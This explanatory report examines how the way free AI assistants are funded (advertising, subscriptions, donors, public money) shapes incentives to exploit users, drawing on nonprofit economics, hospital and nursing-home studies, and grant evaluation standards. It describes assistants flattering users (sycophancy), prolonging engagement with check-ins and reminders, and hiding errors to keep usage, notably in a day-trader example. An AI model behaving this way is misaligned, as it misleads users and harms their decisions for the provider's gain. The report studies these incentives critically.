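# Which pressures shape an AI assistant's behavior when its users pay nothing

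## Who funds free assistants, and what exploiting their users means

A free assistant is an AI assistant whose users pay no fee, so someone else covers the cost of running it, which rises with every message. Donors fund a charity's homework tutor or farm adviser, taxpayers fund a government chatbot, and advertisers, investors or paying customers fund the free version of a commercial product. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 notice *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and SiliconANGLE reports that the vast majority of users are on the free plan or the cheap Go plan.

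An organization can gain by manipulating an assistant's users even if it sells them nothing, so a donor-funded tutor is not necessarily safer than a commercial one. A company that earns more when people stay longer or buy more has a reason to steer them. But a charity also needs good numbers for its next grant, a ministry has to defend its budget, and a developer may train a model on users' ratings however it is funded.

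### Two explanations of why assistants exploit people

One explanation, the business-model view, puts the cause in how the provider earns its money. The central claim of *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist, is that "the problem is the priorities of the corporations who own these platforms." In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches information systems, calls the root problem a structural conflict of interest. Advertising rewards a platform for holding attention, he argues, and the content that holds attention best is often misleading or harmful. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes the advertiser as a second customer, and the one with the real money.

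Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads, holds a milder version. In her New York Times essay *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, which DT Next reprinted, she accepts that ads can pay for broad access and expects the first ones to follow OpenAI's rules. But she worries that the revenue will give the company strong reasons to override those rules later.

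Schneier and Ciriello both propose publicly funded AI as a remedy, so they clearly expect that changing who pays for an assistant would change how it behaves. Their evidence is mostly the history of search engines and social media. Both wrote before the first ad appeared in ChatGPT.

The rival explanation, here called the reward view, is that the problem comes from any procedure that rewards an assistant for being used or liked. The nonprofit LawZero takes this view in *Are you the customer, or the product?*, which argues that a person can pay a monthly subscription and still be the product. Users leave signals each time they chat, such as a thumbs up, another message or a return the next day. These are easy to collect, while checking whether an answer was true or did the user any good is slow and difficult. Developers therefore train on the easy signals, which favor pleasant, confident answers.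 *Affective AI Safety* (2026) attributes a range of emotional harms to the same cause, training objectives that reward engagement, agreement and satisfaction over accuracy or long-term wellbeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious, saying that training on human feedback "may" reward models for manipulating users.

The timing of events offers some support for the reward view. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates ChatGPT's notoriously flattering update to April 2025, more than nine months before OpenAI tested its first ad. Hitzig herself cites reports that the company was already optimizing for daily active users. But OpenAI was selling subscriptions at the time, so the episode counts against blaming advertising alone, but not against blaming the business model more broadly.

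The two views differ on how an assistant should behave if it is run by a charity that collects no money from its users but tunes it to their ratings. It should behave markedly better than a commercial assistant if the business-model view is right, but flatter users about as much if the reward view is right. Both could be partly right if tuning to ratings makes every assistant more prone to flattery and the prospect of revenue determines how much of that effect a provider allows.

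### Five ways to pay for a free assistant

A donor-funded nonprofit is the case people usually have in mind. FarmerChat, the farm-advice assistant of the nonprofit Digital Green, is a current example.

Government services run on public money. The nearest current example among large models is Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed with public funds. It is open source and, as the University of Sydney's Ciriello notes, free from advertising. But Apertus is a model that others can build on, so a ministry's chatbot for citizens would be a better example.

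When a free tier leads to subscriptions, as with Anthropic's assistant Claude, people who pay nothing are also prospective customers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says the company earns revenue from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, and promises no ads in conversations. This arrangement rewards a provider for making people want the paid version. It gives the provider less reason to prolong each chat because, if two subscribers both renew, the one who gets an answer in one message costs less to serve than the one who talks for an hour.

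Advertising pays for part of ChatGPT's free tier. The ads reached an annualized revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and, depending on settings, past chats. It says that ads never influence answers and that advertisers never see conversations.

Finally, investors or a parent company can cover the cost in the hope of later returns. Google's Gemini app fit this description in January 2026, when Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Google had no current plans for ads there. By August, Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) listed Google among the companies exploring chatbot advertising. Real services mix these arrangements. ChatGPT's free tier earns money from ads and recruits subscribers,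 but Tom's Guide's *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?* points out that it still depends on investors to help cover its costs until the expected profits arrive.

User revenue is money that a provider earns from its users through fees or subscriptions, or from advertisers because of those users. Only the donor-funded nonprofit and the government service have none. The other providers earn money because of their free users, or plan to. Their conduct is evidence about what a zero price does by itself, but it cannot settle what happens when a provider also has no user revenue.

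### What counts as exploitation

Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but on unfair terms. A definition for free assistants should cover both kinds, because someone who gets useful help at no charge may be better off overall and still have a complaint.

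Exploiting users here means gaining money, data, usage or standing from them in ways that harm them or that they would reject if they understood what was happening. Usage and standing count because a charity can use them to win grants. Exploitation does not require bad intent, because a provider may benefit from a habit that its assistant acquired in training without anyone planning it.

Exploitation takes four forms in this setting, and an example from LawZero illustrates two of them. A user tells an assistant that he has made money day-trading for three straight months and is thinking of quitting his job to trade full time.

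An assistant that prolongs use responds to a user's plan with excitement and open questions, offers to be available day or night, and proposes a daily check-in. This gives the user reasons to write again but no assessment of the plan. It raises engagement, which is usually measured in messages, sessions or minutes. Anthropic observes that the most useful exchange may be a short one, so increasing engagement can make an assistant less helpful. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, because it was explaining why it refuses ads that a competitor accepts, but the point holds regardless.

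An assistant can also exploit the trader by flattering him, telling him that three months of gains show a real edge and that he should trust himself. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A useful reply would explain that three months is too short to tell skill from a favorable market, and would ask about his losses, taxes and savings. Knowing about sycophancy may not protect people. According to *Affective AI Safety*, Chandra and colleagues showed formally that a sycophantic assistant can draw even a perfectly rational user into a spiral of false belief, and that the effect persists when the user has been warned.

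Data collection matters more with chatbots than with most software because people tell them so much. Hitzig lists medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God. Such records have uses besides advertising. CivAI's *You're still the product* describes how free users' chats help a company improve its models, which it can then sell for other work. Collecting data becomes exploitative when users would object if they understood what the provider kept and why.

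A provider can also hide errors or limits. An assistant that admits it does not know an answer may lose the user to a rival, so the provider can benefit more from a confident guess. The provider can likewise hide the assistant's known failure rate from both users and funders.

Ordinary persuasion falls outside the definition. A tutor who urges a tired pupil to finish an exercise is trying to change what the pupil does, but the pupil could accept the reasons after thinking them over. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation by its deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy. An earlier definition, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), covers outputs that are likely to change a person's beliefs or conduct, work by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and tend to impair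 the person's decision-making. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Manipulation and exploitation overlap only partly, because a provider can take data without persuading anyone.

Honest failure is also different from exploitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such an answer can badly hurt a patient without benefiting the provider. It becomes exploitation if the provider learns of the fault and hides it to protect usage or reputation. A model that gives wrong answers confidently because raters liked confidence falls awkwardly between the two. A transcript alone will rarely show which of these happened, so one has to look at how the provider shaped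 the assistant.

### How a provider sets an assistant's behavior

A language model is first trained to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Its developer then uses preference training to make it more likely to produce answers that people or automated judges rate higher. This requires scoring more answers than people can rate, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings.

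A common method starts from comparisons. Raters see two answers, A and B, and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and training fits the scores so that

probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores mean raters are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead means they should prefer A about 88% of the time. The assistant then learns to write answers with high scores. The scores reflect only what raters noticed and cared about, so praise they enjoyed raises an answer's score, while a mistake they missed doesn't lower it.

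The ratings can also come straight from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, whose users attach a heart to roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers collected one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label for whether the answer got a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of one. The assistant then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the researchers scored them and used the best for the next adjustment. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the researchers tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts.

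This procedure does not involve price. Hearts are one possible training signal, meaning information used to adjust a model. Han and colleagues also list thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether the user comes back the next day. A charity could collect all of these. But staff choose how much weight to give each signal, and that is one point where funding could have an influence.

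Providers also have cheaper tools, such as standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, telling it to be brief or to end with a question. A small charity that rents a company's model may have few other tools, so its assistant keeps whatever habits the model acquired in the company's training. Interface defaults matter too, because many people never change them. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free-tier users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. The settings a provider turns on by default, and what users must give up to turn them off, can affect users as much as the wording of an answer.

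The last tool is the A/B test, in which a provider shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares a metric. Han and colleagues ran a three-way variant, giving each version at least a million prompts and comparing how often users left hearts. A/B tests can shape an assistant even when the provider never trains on user reactions. If a team releases only the updates that raise retention (the share of users who come back after first use), then over many updates it selects for whatever brings people back, which includes better answers and may include flattery.

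### From the funder to the user

A funder is whoever pays for the assistant in the users' place. For a funder's wishes to affect how the assistant treats people, they must first shape a reported metric. That metric must then influence a training signal or product decision, which must in turn change the assistant's behavior toward the user.

Suppose a foundation funds a charity's free assistant to help farmers harvest more. Harvests take seasons to measure, so the charity reports monthly users instead. That count is a proxy metric, an easily collected number that stands in for a benefit that is hard to measure. When the count falls, the charity tests a version with daily reminders and warmer replies against the old one. More farmers return to the new version, so the charity keeps it. Some farmers now get messages they have no use for and kind words about bad planting plans, though no one took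 their money or wished them ill.

Any of these steps can also fail. The foundation may insist on crop results, or the charity may report user counts but ignore them when it designs the product. Farmers may return mainly for advice that worked, in which case user counts are a good proxy for whether the advice helps.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does not optimize for time spent. The reports that Hitzig cites concern a different metric, daily active users. Both could be true, because a provider could keep every chat short and still reward its assistant for bringing people back every day.

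No study has varied only whether users pay and then measured how an assistant behaves. The existing evidence covers separate steps. Grant documents can show what funders ask providers to count, and training experiments can show how a signal changes a model's answers. Audits of finished apps document behavior, but the auditors usually don't have access to the decisions that produced it.

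## What economic theory predicts, and how nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes behave

Economists were studying whether nonprofits treat people better than companies do long before chatbots existed. They usually studied hospitals, nursing homes, schools and relief charities, where the people served often can't tell good service from bad. Their work covers one step between funder and user, which is how the source of an organization's money affects its managers' decisions. It gives reason to expect a charity to show more restraint than a company, but also to pursue whatever its funders measure.

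### Why people trust nonprofits with quality they can't check

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard account in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Markets protect buyers who can judge what they bought, because a disappointed buyer can complain, sue or go elsewhere. This protection is much weaker when quality is hard to see. A parent isn't at the nursery all day to see how it treats a child, and someone who pays to send food to strangers abroad doesn't see whether it arrives.

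Hansmann called this problem contract failure. He saw a response to it in the nondistribution constraint, which bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to owners or anyone else who controls it. A nonprofit may still earn a surplus, but its managers can't keep it, so they gain less by cheating the buyer. A buyer who knows this has a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modeled this argument in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. In their model, an entrepreneur collects payment before choosing the quality, which no court can verify. Cutting quality saves money, all of which a for-profit owner keeps as income. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy the savings only as perquisites, such as a better office, longer vacations or an easier workday. Each dollar of perquisites is worth *d* dollars to them, where *d* is less than 1. Each unit of quality cut also makes either kind of entrepreneur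 worse off by a non-cash amount, *b*, because their reputation suffers or because they care about their customers.

Suppose a school could save $100 by hiring a less competent teacher, and that doing so would cost its head the equivalent of $60 in reputation and conscience. A for-profit owner gains 100, loses 60 and hires the worse teacher. If *d* is one half, the head of a nonprofit gains only 50 and keeps the better one. More generally, let *c*′(*q*) be the cost of one more unit of quality, which rises as quality improves. The for-profit owner stops improving quality where

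*c*′(*q*) = *b*,

and the nonprofit continues until

*c*′(*q*) = *b* / *d*.

Since *d* is less than 1, the nonprofit stops later and provides more of the quality that nobody can verify.

This can work even if the people who run the nonprofit are no kinder, but *b* has to be greater than zero. If cutting quality doesn't hurt managers' reputations or trouble their consciences, they still benefit from doing it, even if only half as much, so the nonprofit cuts quality too. Flattery complicates this because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that poor quality damages a reputation, but users who enjoy flattery may recommend the assistant to their friends. The concern for reputation that keeps a school from cutting quality could then encourage a chatbot charity to flatter its users.

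*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's benefit from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The school example shows how that comparison can mislead. If the worse teacher saved $200, the nonprofit's head would gain 100, still only half the owner's 200, but both gains would exceed 60, so both schools would hire the worse teacher.

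In a second version of the model, perquisites lose value as they accumulate, because someone who already has a good office has little use for a better one. Glaeser and Shleifer show that an unrestricted gift then raises quality, since it makes the next dollar saved by cutting corners worth less to the person who runs the nonprofit. That result applies to money that arrives regardless of what the charity does next. A grant that pays for each additional user increases the reward for keeping that user. Two grants of the same size could therefore have opposite effects on how a charity tunes its assistant.

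### How effort moves toward whatever is measured

Paying for results can lead people to neglect work that isn't measured, a problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate with schoolteachers. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expect them to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression to drill the basic skills the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly and teachers respond strongly to money.

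In the simplest case, a worker divides hours between two equally tiring tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Any bonus for the measured task makes an hour spent on it worth more to the worker than an hour spent on the other, so the worker spends every hour on the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage and ask the worker to divide the time sensibly.

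Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Lateness is easy to measure, but a contractor who hurries may skimp on details the homeowner can't put in a contract. Their result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for teachers and charity staff.

Not all tasks compete. When the unmeasured task can't be rewarded at all, the best reward for the measured one rises and falls with

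*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

Here *B*₁ is the benefit of slightly more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the benefit of slightly more effort on the unmeasured one. *C*₁₂ is positive if working on one task makes the other more burdensome, and negative if it makes the other easier. *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. The reward should be larger when *C*₁₂ is negative and smaller when it is positive, in which case it can even become a penalty.

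Rewarding the farm-advice charity for its monthly user count does little damage if its staff win users mainly by checking advice against local soils and crops. But it pulls staff away from that work if reminders bring more farmers back. According to the theory, then, the harm from rewarding user counts depends on what a team would have to neglect to raise them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways around the problem. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. For example, a charity might judge its outreach staff by how many farmers they sign up, and pay the people who tune the assistant's answers a fixed salary with no usage target. Rules can also replace rewards when performance is hard to assess. A funder who can't measure the accuracy of advice can still forbid daily notifications.

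None of this reasoning depends on who owns the organization. The party setting the targets could be a shareholder, a ministry or a foundation.

### A charity's paying customer is its donor

Glaeser and Shleifer write that someone who gives to a nonprofit to support a favorite project or gain social standing is "best thought of as" a customer, who pays for a particular service or prestige. A donor to a free assistant usually receives a report, while other people receive the answers. For example, a foundation that pays for a homework tutor sees how many pupils used it. The pupils see what the tutor told them, but they don't decide whether to renew the grant.

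Users therefore lack a subscriber's power to reduce the provider's revenue directly by leaving. When a pupil leaves a charity that tutors for free, the charity saves the cost of serving that pupil, and it loses money only if its funder notices and cares.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes Hansmann for treating donors and customers alike. It argues that contract failure helps explain nonprofits designed to satisfy donors, but not those designed to satisfy customers. If that is right, the nondistribution constraint assures donors that nobody will pocket their gifts, but gives users no similar assurance about the service. A charity can spend every dollar on its assistant, as promised, and still tune it to produce the numbers donors like.

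Some donors want only a better service, and Glaeser and Shleifer model them as a separate case. These donors' interests are closer to the user's, but they still have to find out how good the service is. Satisfaction surveys may not help much, because a flattered user may well report being satisfied.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real provider. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, and a more flattering version would keep 100 who would otherwise leave. The provider's gain from switching to that version is

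100 × (*p* + *m* − *c*),

where *p* is revenue per user, *m* is the grant money or standing that the provider receives for each user it can count, and *c* is the cost of serving one user.

| Provider | *p* | *m* | *c* | Gain from keeping 100 more users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling subscriptions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| Charity whose grant depends on user numbers | 0 | 5 | 1 | 400 |
| Charity with a fixed grant and no credit for usage | 0 | 0 | 1 | −100 |

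The company and the charity with the usage-based grant have the same reason to flatter users. Removing user payments changes this incentive only if no other reward for usage replaces them, so the effect depends largely on what charities must count under their grant agreements.

The charity with a fixed grant loses money on every user it keeps, so it has no financial reason to flatter anyone but does have one to shed users, especially those who write often or need long answers. It could impose tight message limits, switch to a cheaper and less accurate model, or leave a confusing sign-up page unfixed. An organization can also save money by moving people to a cheaper service, which is one possible explanation for an American charity's decision to replace its eating-disorder helpline with a chatbot.

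Now suppose that managers care about their users as well as money, and put the harm done by flattery at 300, in the same units. The company gains 400 from flattery, more than the harm, so it flatters. The charity's managers value its surplus at half, as in the school example, because nobody can keep it for themselves. With *m* at 5, the charity's gain of 400 is worth 200 to them, so they don't flatter. If the funder raises *m* to 10, the gain becomes 900, worth 450 to them, and they flatter too.

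Under these assumptions, the company starts to flatter users once each brings in more than 4, and the charity starts to flatter them once each brings in more than 7. Nonprofit status therefore protects users who bring in between 4 and 7 but makes no difference above 7.

The halving applies only to money, though. The law stops a charity's director from taking home the surplus, but not from enjoying an award, a speaking invitation or a better job that comes from running a popular service. If *m* = 5 consists entirely of such rewards, managers value the extra users at the full 500. The serving cost still comes out of surplus, so they subtract only 50 for it. That leaves 450, so they flatter, which they wouldn't do if the same *m* were a cash grant.

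Now suppose the funder pays 5 only for each user whom an independent check finds better off. If none of the 100 extra users pass, the charity loses 100 from flattery. If a share *s* of them pass, it gains 100 × (5*s* − 1), which is positive only when more than a fifth pass. Flattery can also harm users who would have stayed anyway. If it causes 40 of them to fail a check they would otherwise have passed, the charity loses another 200.

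Paying a charity for verified benefit therefore considerably weakens its motive to flatter users, if the check is sound. But it also tempts the charity to choose users who are likely to pass, because it earns more from them. A charity that runs an AI tutor, for example, might recruit in schools where pupils were already improving.

### How California hospitals responded to a payment for poor patients

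Hospitals provide evidence about that temptation, because both nonprofits and companies run them in the United States. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) studied a California program that began in 1990 and paid extra to hospitals that treated many poor people. To qualify, a hospital had to devote at least 25% of its costs to patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It then received a bonus for each day of Medicaid care, and the bonus rose from $240 to $1,052 as that share increased. A typical hospital just below 25% could collect $3 million the following year by attracting a few more poor patients.

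Uninsured patients counted toward the 25% but earned no daily bonus, and they usually couldn't pay their bills. The program thus made poor patients profitable only if they had insurance.

Duggan followed 397 general hospitals from 1987 to 1995. At the start, local governments owned 85 of them, and nonprofits or companies owned the rest. He compared changes in Medicaid admissions at hospitals above or slightly below the line with changes at hospitals further from it, adjusting for the expansion of Medicaid eligibility in those years. If the nondistribution constraint weakens financial incentives, nonprofit hospitals should have responded less than company-owned ones.

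He found no significant difference between the two kinds of private hospital. Both attracted the newly profitable Medicaid patients and continued to avoid the uninsured. Government hospitals had treated more than 42% of the state's Medicaid patients before the program, and 29% five years later. Over the same period, their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%.

Duggan also found that for every $100 a hospital received from the program, its net worth rose by $85 at nonprofits and $100 at for-profits, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both kinds of hospital put most of the money into financial assets, and neither detectably increased its spending on care. Infant mortality fell no faster in areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals. He concluded that the managers of nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than those of for-profit ones.

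The design is stronger than most in this field because the state changed the incentive for everyone at once and Duggan could observe the same hospitals before and after. The study establishes that nonprofits pursued a countable, well-paid target about as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did. It doesn't show whether they would have harmed patients to reach it, since admitting a Medicaid patient doesn't exploit that patient, and some may have preferred the private hospital. A nonprofit could also have saved the money and spent it on care after 1995.

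Government hospitals behaved differently because they couldn't keep what they earned. For every $100 the hospitals received from the program, local governments cut their subsidies by about $100. The managers of a ministry's chatbot could be in a similar position. If the treasury takes back whatever the service earns, they have no financial reason to chase users and little to improve the service.

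A nonprofit's behavior depends on its competitors as well as its legal form. In a follow-up, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more to the same program than those in areas with few. Assistants run by charities have commercial rivals almost everywhere, so this finding suggests that nonprofit status alone may not restrain them.

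### What nursing home studies find

Nursing homes come closer to the situation Hansmann had in mind, because many residents can't judge their care, complain about it or move out. Glaeser and Shleifer mention earlier evidence that for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm. A visiting relative might not recognize this as poor care.

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009), still the largest synthesis, reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favored nonprofit homes, and in three, every significant difference favored for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or found no significant difference. Among the 34 studies that compared for-profit homes only with privately owned nonprofits, every significant difference favored the nonprofits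 in 16 and the for-profit homes in none.

The average differences were modest. Nonprofit homes provided about 11% more staff time, or roughly 25 minutes more per resident each day. Their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers (wounds from lying or sitting in one position too long), which meant about six fewer residents with ulcers per thousand. Nonprofits also used physical restraints less and had fewer violations in government inspections, but chance could explain both results.

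*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (2016) repeats the review's estimate that the United States would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all its nursing homes. The estimate holds only if ownership causes the difference. Comondore and colleagues found no randomized trials and didn't expect any, since nobody is likely to assign homes to owners at random. Most of the studies they reviewed were American, and results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

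Newer studies from other countries have mostly found similar results. Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, used records of 205,079 people who entered Australian nursing homes between 2013 and 2018. They matched residents of different kinds of home on age, health conditions, medications, earlier hospital stays and other characteristics, then followed them for a year. In cities, the death rate was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit homes. It was 17% higher in the less remote regional areas and no different in the most remote areas. Residents of the two kinds of home were about equally likely to need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay.

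Mortality is harder to manipulate than an inspection score, so this result is more persuasive than most. But the study had no usable measure of how much care each resident needed on arrival, so for-profit homes may have admitted frailer people. The results for government homes were mixed. In cities and the less remote regional areas, their residents had fewer unplanned hospital stays than residents of nonprofit homes, but in those regional areas they also had a 20% higher death rate.

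In England, *Resident funding and care home quality* (2025) found that charities and other third-sector providers were 1.35 times as likely as for-profit ones to earn one of the top two inspection ratings, and local authority homes were 2.18 times as likely. In *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015) examined audits of 10,168 homes and found that for-profit homes had lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10% less. Some of the quality gap may therefore be due to the other homes' higher prices rather than their owners' motives.

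Winblad, Blomqvist and Karlsson's *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* (2017) found no such gap in Sweden, where nonprofit and for-profit homes did not differ significantly in either staffing and facilities or the way they delivered care. Nistotskaya and Dahlstrom (2024) conducted a rapid review of studies on COVID-19 in care homes and found no consistent link between ownership and infections or deaths. Outbreaks may depend more on how widely a virus is circulating nearby than on managers' decisions, so they are a weaker test of hidden quality than staffing or sedation.

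The hospital and nursing home findings can be reconciled. Duggan measured how hospitals responded to something the state counted and paid for by the day, while most of the nursing home studies measured aspects of care that nobody bought by the unit. A nonprofit could be somewhat more careful where no one is counting, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies, and still pursue a paid target as hard as any company, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect. The studies cover different industries and use different methods, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

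### Why AI assistants may not follow the same pattern

The most important difference is that these nonprofits charge for their services. A nonprofit hospital earns money from its patients or their insurers just as a for-profit hospital does, and nursing homes of both kinds may take private and public money. In the notation of the worked example, *p* is well above zero for both nonprofits and for-profits. Because the studies compare organizations that are allowed to distribute a surplus with organizations that aren't, they lack the comparison needed for free assistants, which is between organizations that earn money from users and those that don't.

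These studies also provide little evidence about donors. Duggan notes that hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labor than the typical nonprofit. A charity that depends on three large grants may be more attentive to its funders than any hospital in his sample, which could make its behavior better or worse.

Poor quality also arises differently. A nursing home lowers quality when someone decides to hire fewer nurses, and that decision appears in the accounts. A charity that rents a company's model may inherit its tendency to flatter users without anyone there choosing it. The charity's good intentions then protect its users less than a nursing home manager's would protect residents, because they help only if someone notices the problem and has the money and skill to fix it.

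An assistant's user can leave much more easily than a nursing home resident, who may be frail and have nowhere else to go. In principle, this ability to leave should discipline a bad provider, but only when people dislike what is bad for them. A resident with a pressure ulcer is in pain, but a trader whose assistant praises his plan to quit his job may be happy with the service until he runs out of money.

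## What grant calls and funders' evaluation standards ask for

Economic theory predicts that effort moves toward whatever a funder measures, so it matters a lot what the funders of AI projects want to see. Their calls for proposals often don't define success. Researchers and donors have written standards to fill that gap, and the main one lists usage among the minimum things a charity should measure and recommends experiments to increase it. It also includes safeguards, but the strongest tend to come late in a product's life.

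### What 35 funding documents asked for

*Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, including foundations, government agencies, nonprofits and technology companies. In these documents, the funders offered or announced about $410 million for AI projects with a social purpose.

The researchers searched Google as an applicant might, combining terms such as "public health" or "equity" with terms for AI and for grants. They got 296 links and followed references in them to further programs. They kept documents that came directly from a funder, concerned using AI or data science on a social problem, and gave details such as amounts and eligibility rules. Two of them independently coded three documents to identify themes. One then coded the full set, and a colleague reviewed each document.

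Many of the programs aimed to deploy new AI systems or expand existing ones, but the documents rarely specified who would judge a deployed system or how. Lin and colleagues therefore inferred what funders wanted from the criteria for choosing proposals. Google's AI Impact Challenge, which offered $25 million, listed impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability. Its impact criterion called for a clear plan to deploy the model, and its scalability criterion suggested metrics such as speed, accuracy and cost. Amazon's program expected publications, code releases, blog posts and talks. An applicant could do well on most of these criteria without showing that the work had benefited anyone.

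A scalability criterion favors projects that can reach many people cheaply, even though it doesn't set a usage target. The obvious way to show an assistant's reach is to count its users.

Some funders also asked applicants to involve or benefit the people their work affects. Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, required applicants to share the benefits with the people who supplied the data or with their community. The Wellcome Trust's mental health prize for Africa required each team to include people who had lived with mental health problems, and gave community engagement 10% of the score. Science Foundation Ireland went further and asked teams to identify their key measures of success together with the people they meant to help. That gives beneficiaries some control over how success is measured, which users of a free assistant usually lack.

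Short grants may do as much as the criteria to push charities toward results they can measure quickly. Grants lasted from three months to five years, with a median of 18 months, and few programs paid to keep a system running afterward. A Gates Foundation call for uses of large language models in poorer countries paid $100,000 per project for up to three months, which may be too short to see a harvest.

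Lin and colleagues don't present their sample as representative. It covers only English-language documents, and funders may choose projects that differ from what their calls describe. The researchers also say they began from the view that these partnerships involve power imbalances. Eighteen of the documents date from 2022 or earlier, before charities could easily build a chatbot on a large language model. The study is therefore better evidence that funders leave success undefined than that they ask for user numbers when they fund assistants.

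### The four levels of the evaluation playbook

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) offers the definitions that many calls lack. The center, a think tank, brought together 30 experts in computing, economics, gender studies and development, who agreed on a set of tests for AI tools in low- and middle-income countries. The playbook is mainly for teams that build such tools, but it also suggests that funders use it to define good evaluation and "encourage grantee adherence." It has four levels, each with a minimum that every team should meet.

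| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three criteria, including a safety measure, with pass marks; 30 to 50 sample exchanges; expert review |
| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Counts of people who use it once (activation) and repeatedly (retention); conversations with users; an A/B test of improvements |
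| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | A behavioral measure and a short self-report; an early warning of harm; a check against real outcomes |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as learning, health or income? | A comparison with people who don't have the product; one fixed version or a few; cost data |

At Level 1, a team collects typical messages with ideal replies, scores the assistant's answers against them, and tries to provoke bad answers. These tests can catch dangerous medical or farming advice, and a team could include a message from a user who wants praise for a bad plan. But the minimum set is small, and if a fault appears in one answer in 50, a set of 50 exchanges will miss it about 36% of the time.

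At Level 2, the team follows people from sign-up to regular use, finds where they give up, and uses A/B tests to see which changes keep more of them. A charity that follows this advice can report retention to its funders and also uses it to choose between versions of the product.

Such tests can affect how an assistant talks. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, an early version of the four levels by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, suggests that the makers of a farming coach could test whether a chatty or a concise chatbot better improves engagement and retention. If the chatty one does better, farmers get longer conversations whether or not the extra words help them.

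Successive versions of Level 2 have also moved closer to measuring usage alone. Abrol and colleagues defined the test as whether people use the product as intended. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, which launched the first playbook, defined it as whether the product facilitates "meaningful interactions." The April 2026 version tests whether the product engages and retains users. A tutor that sends daily reminders might pass this newest test but fail both older ones.

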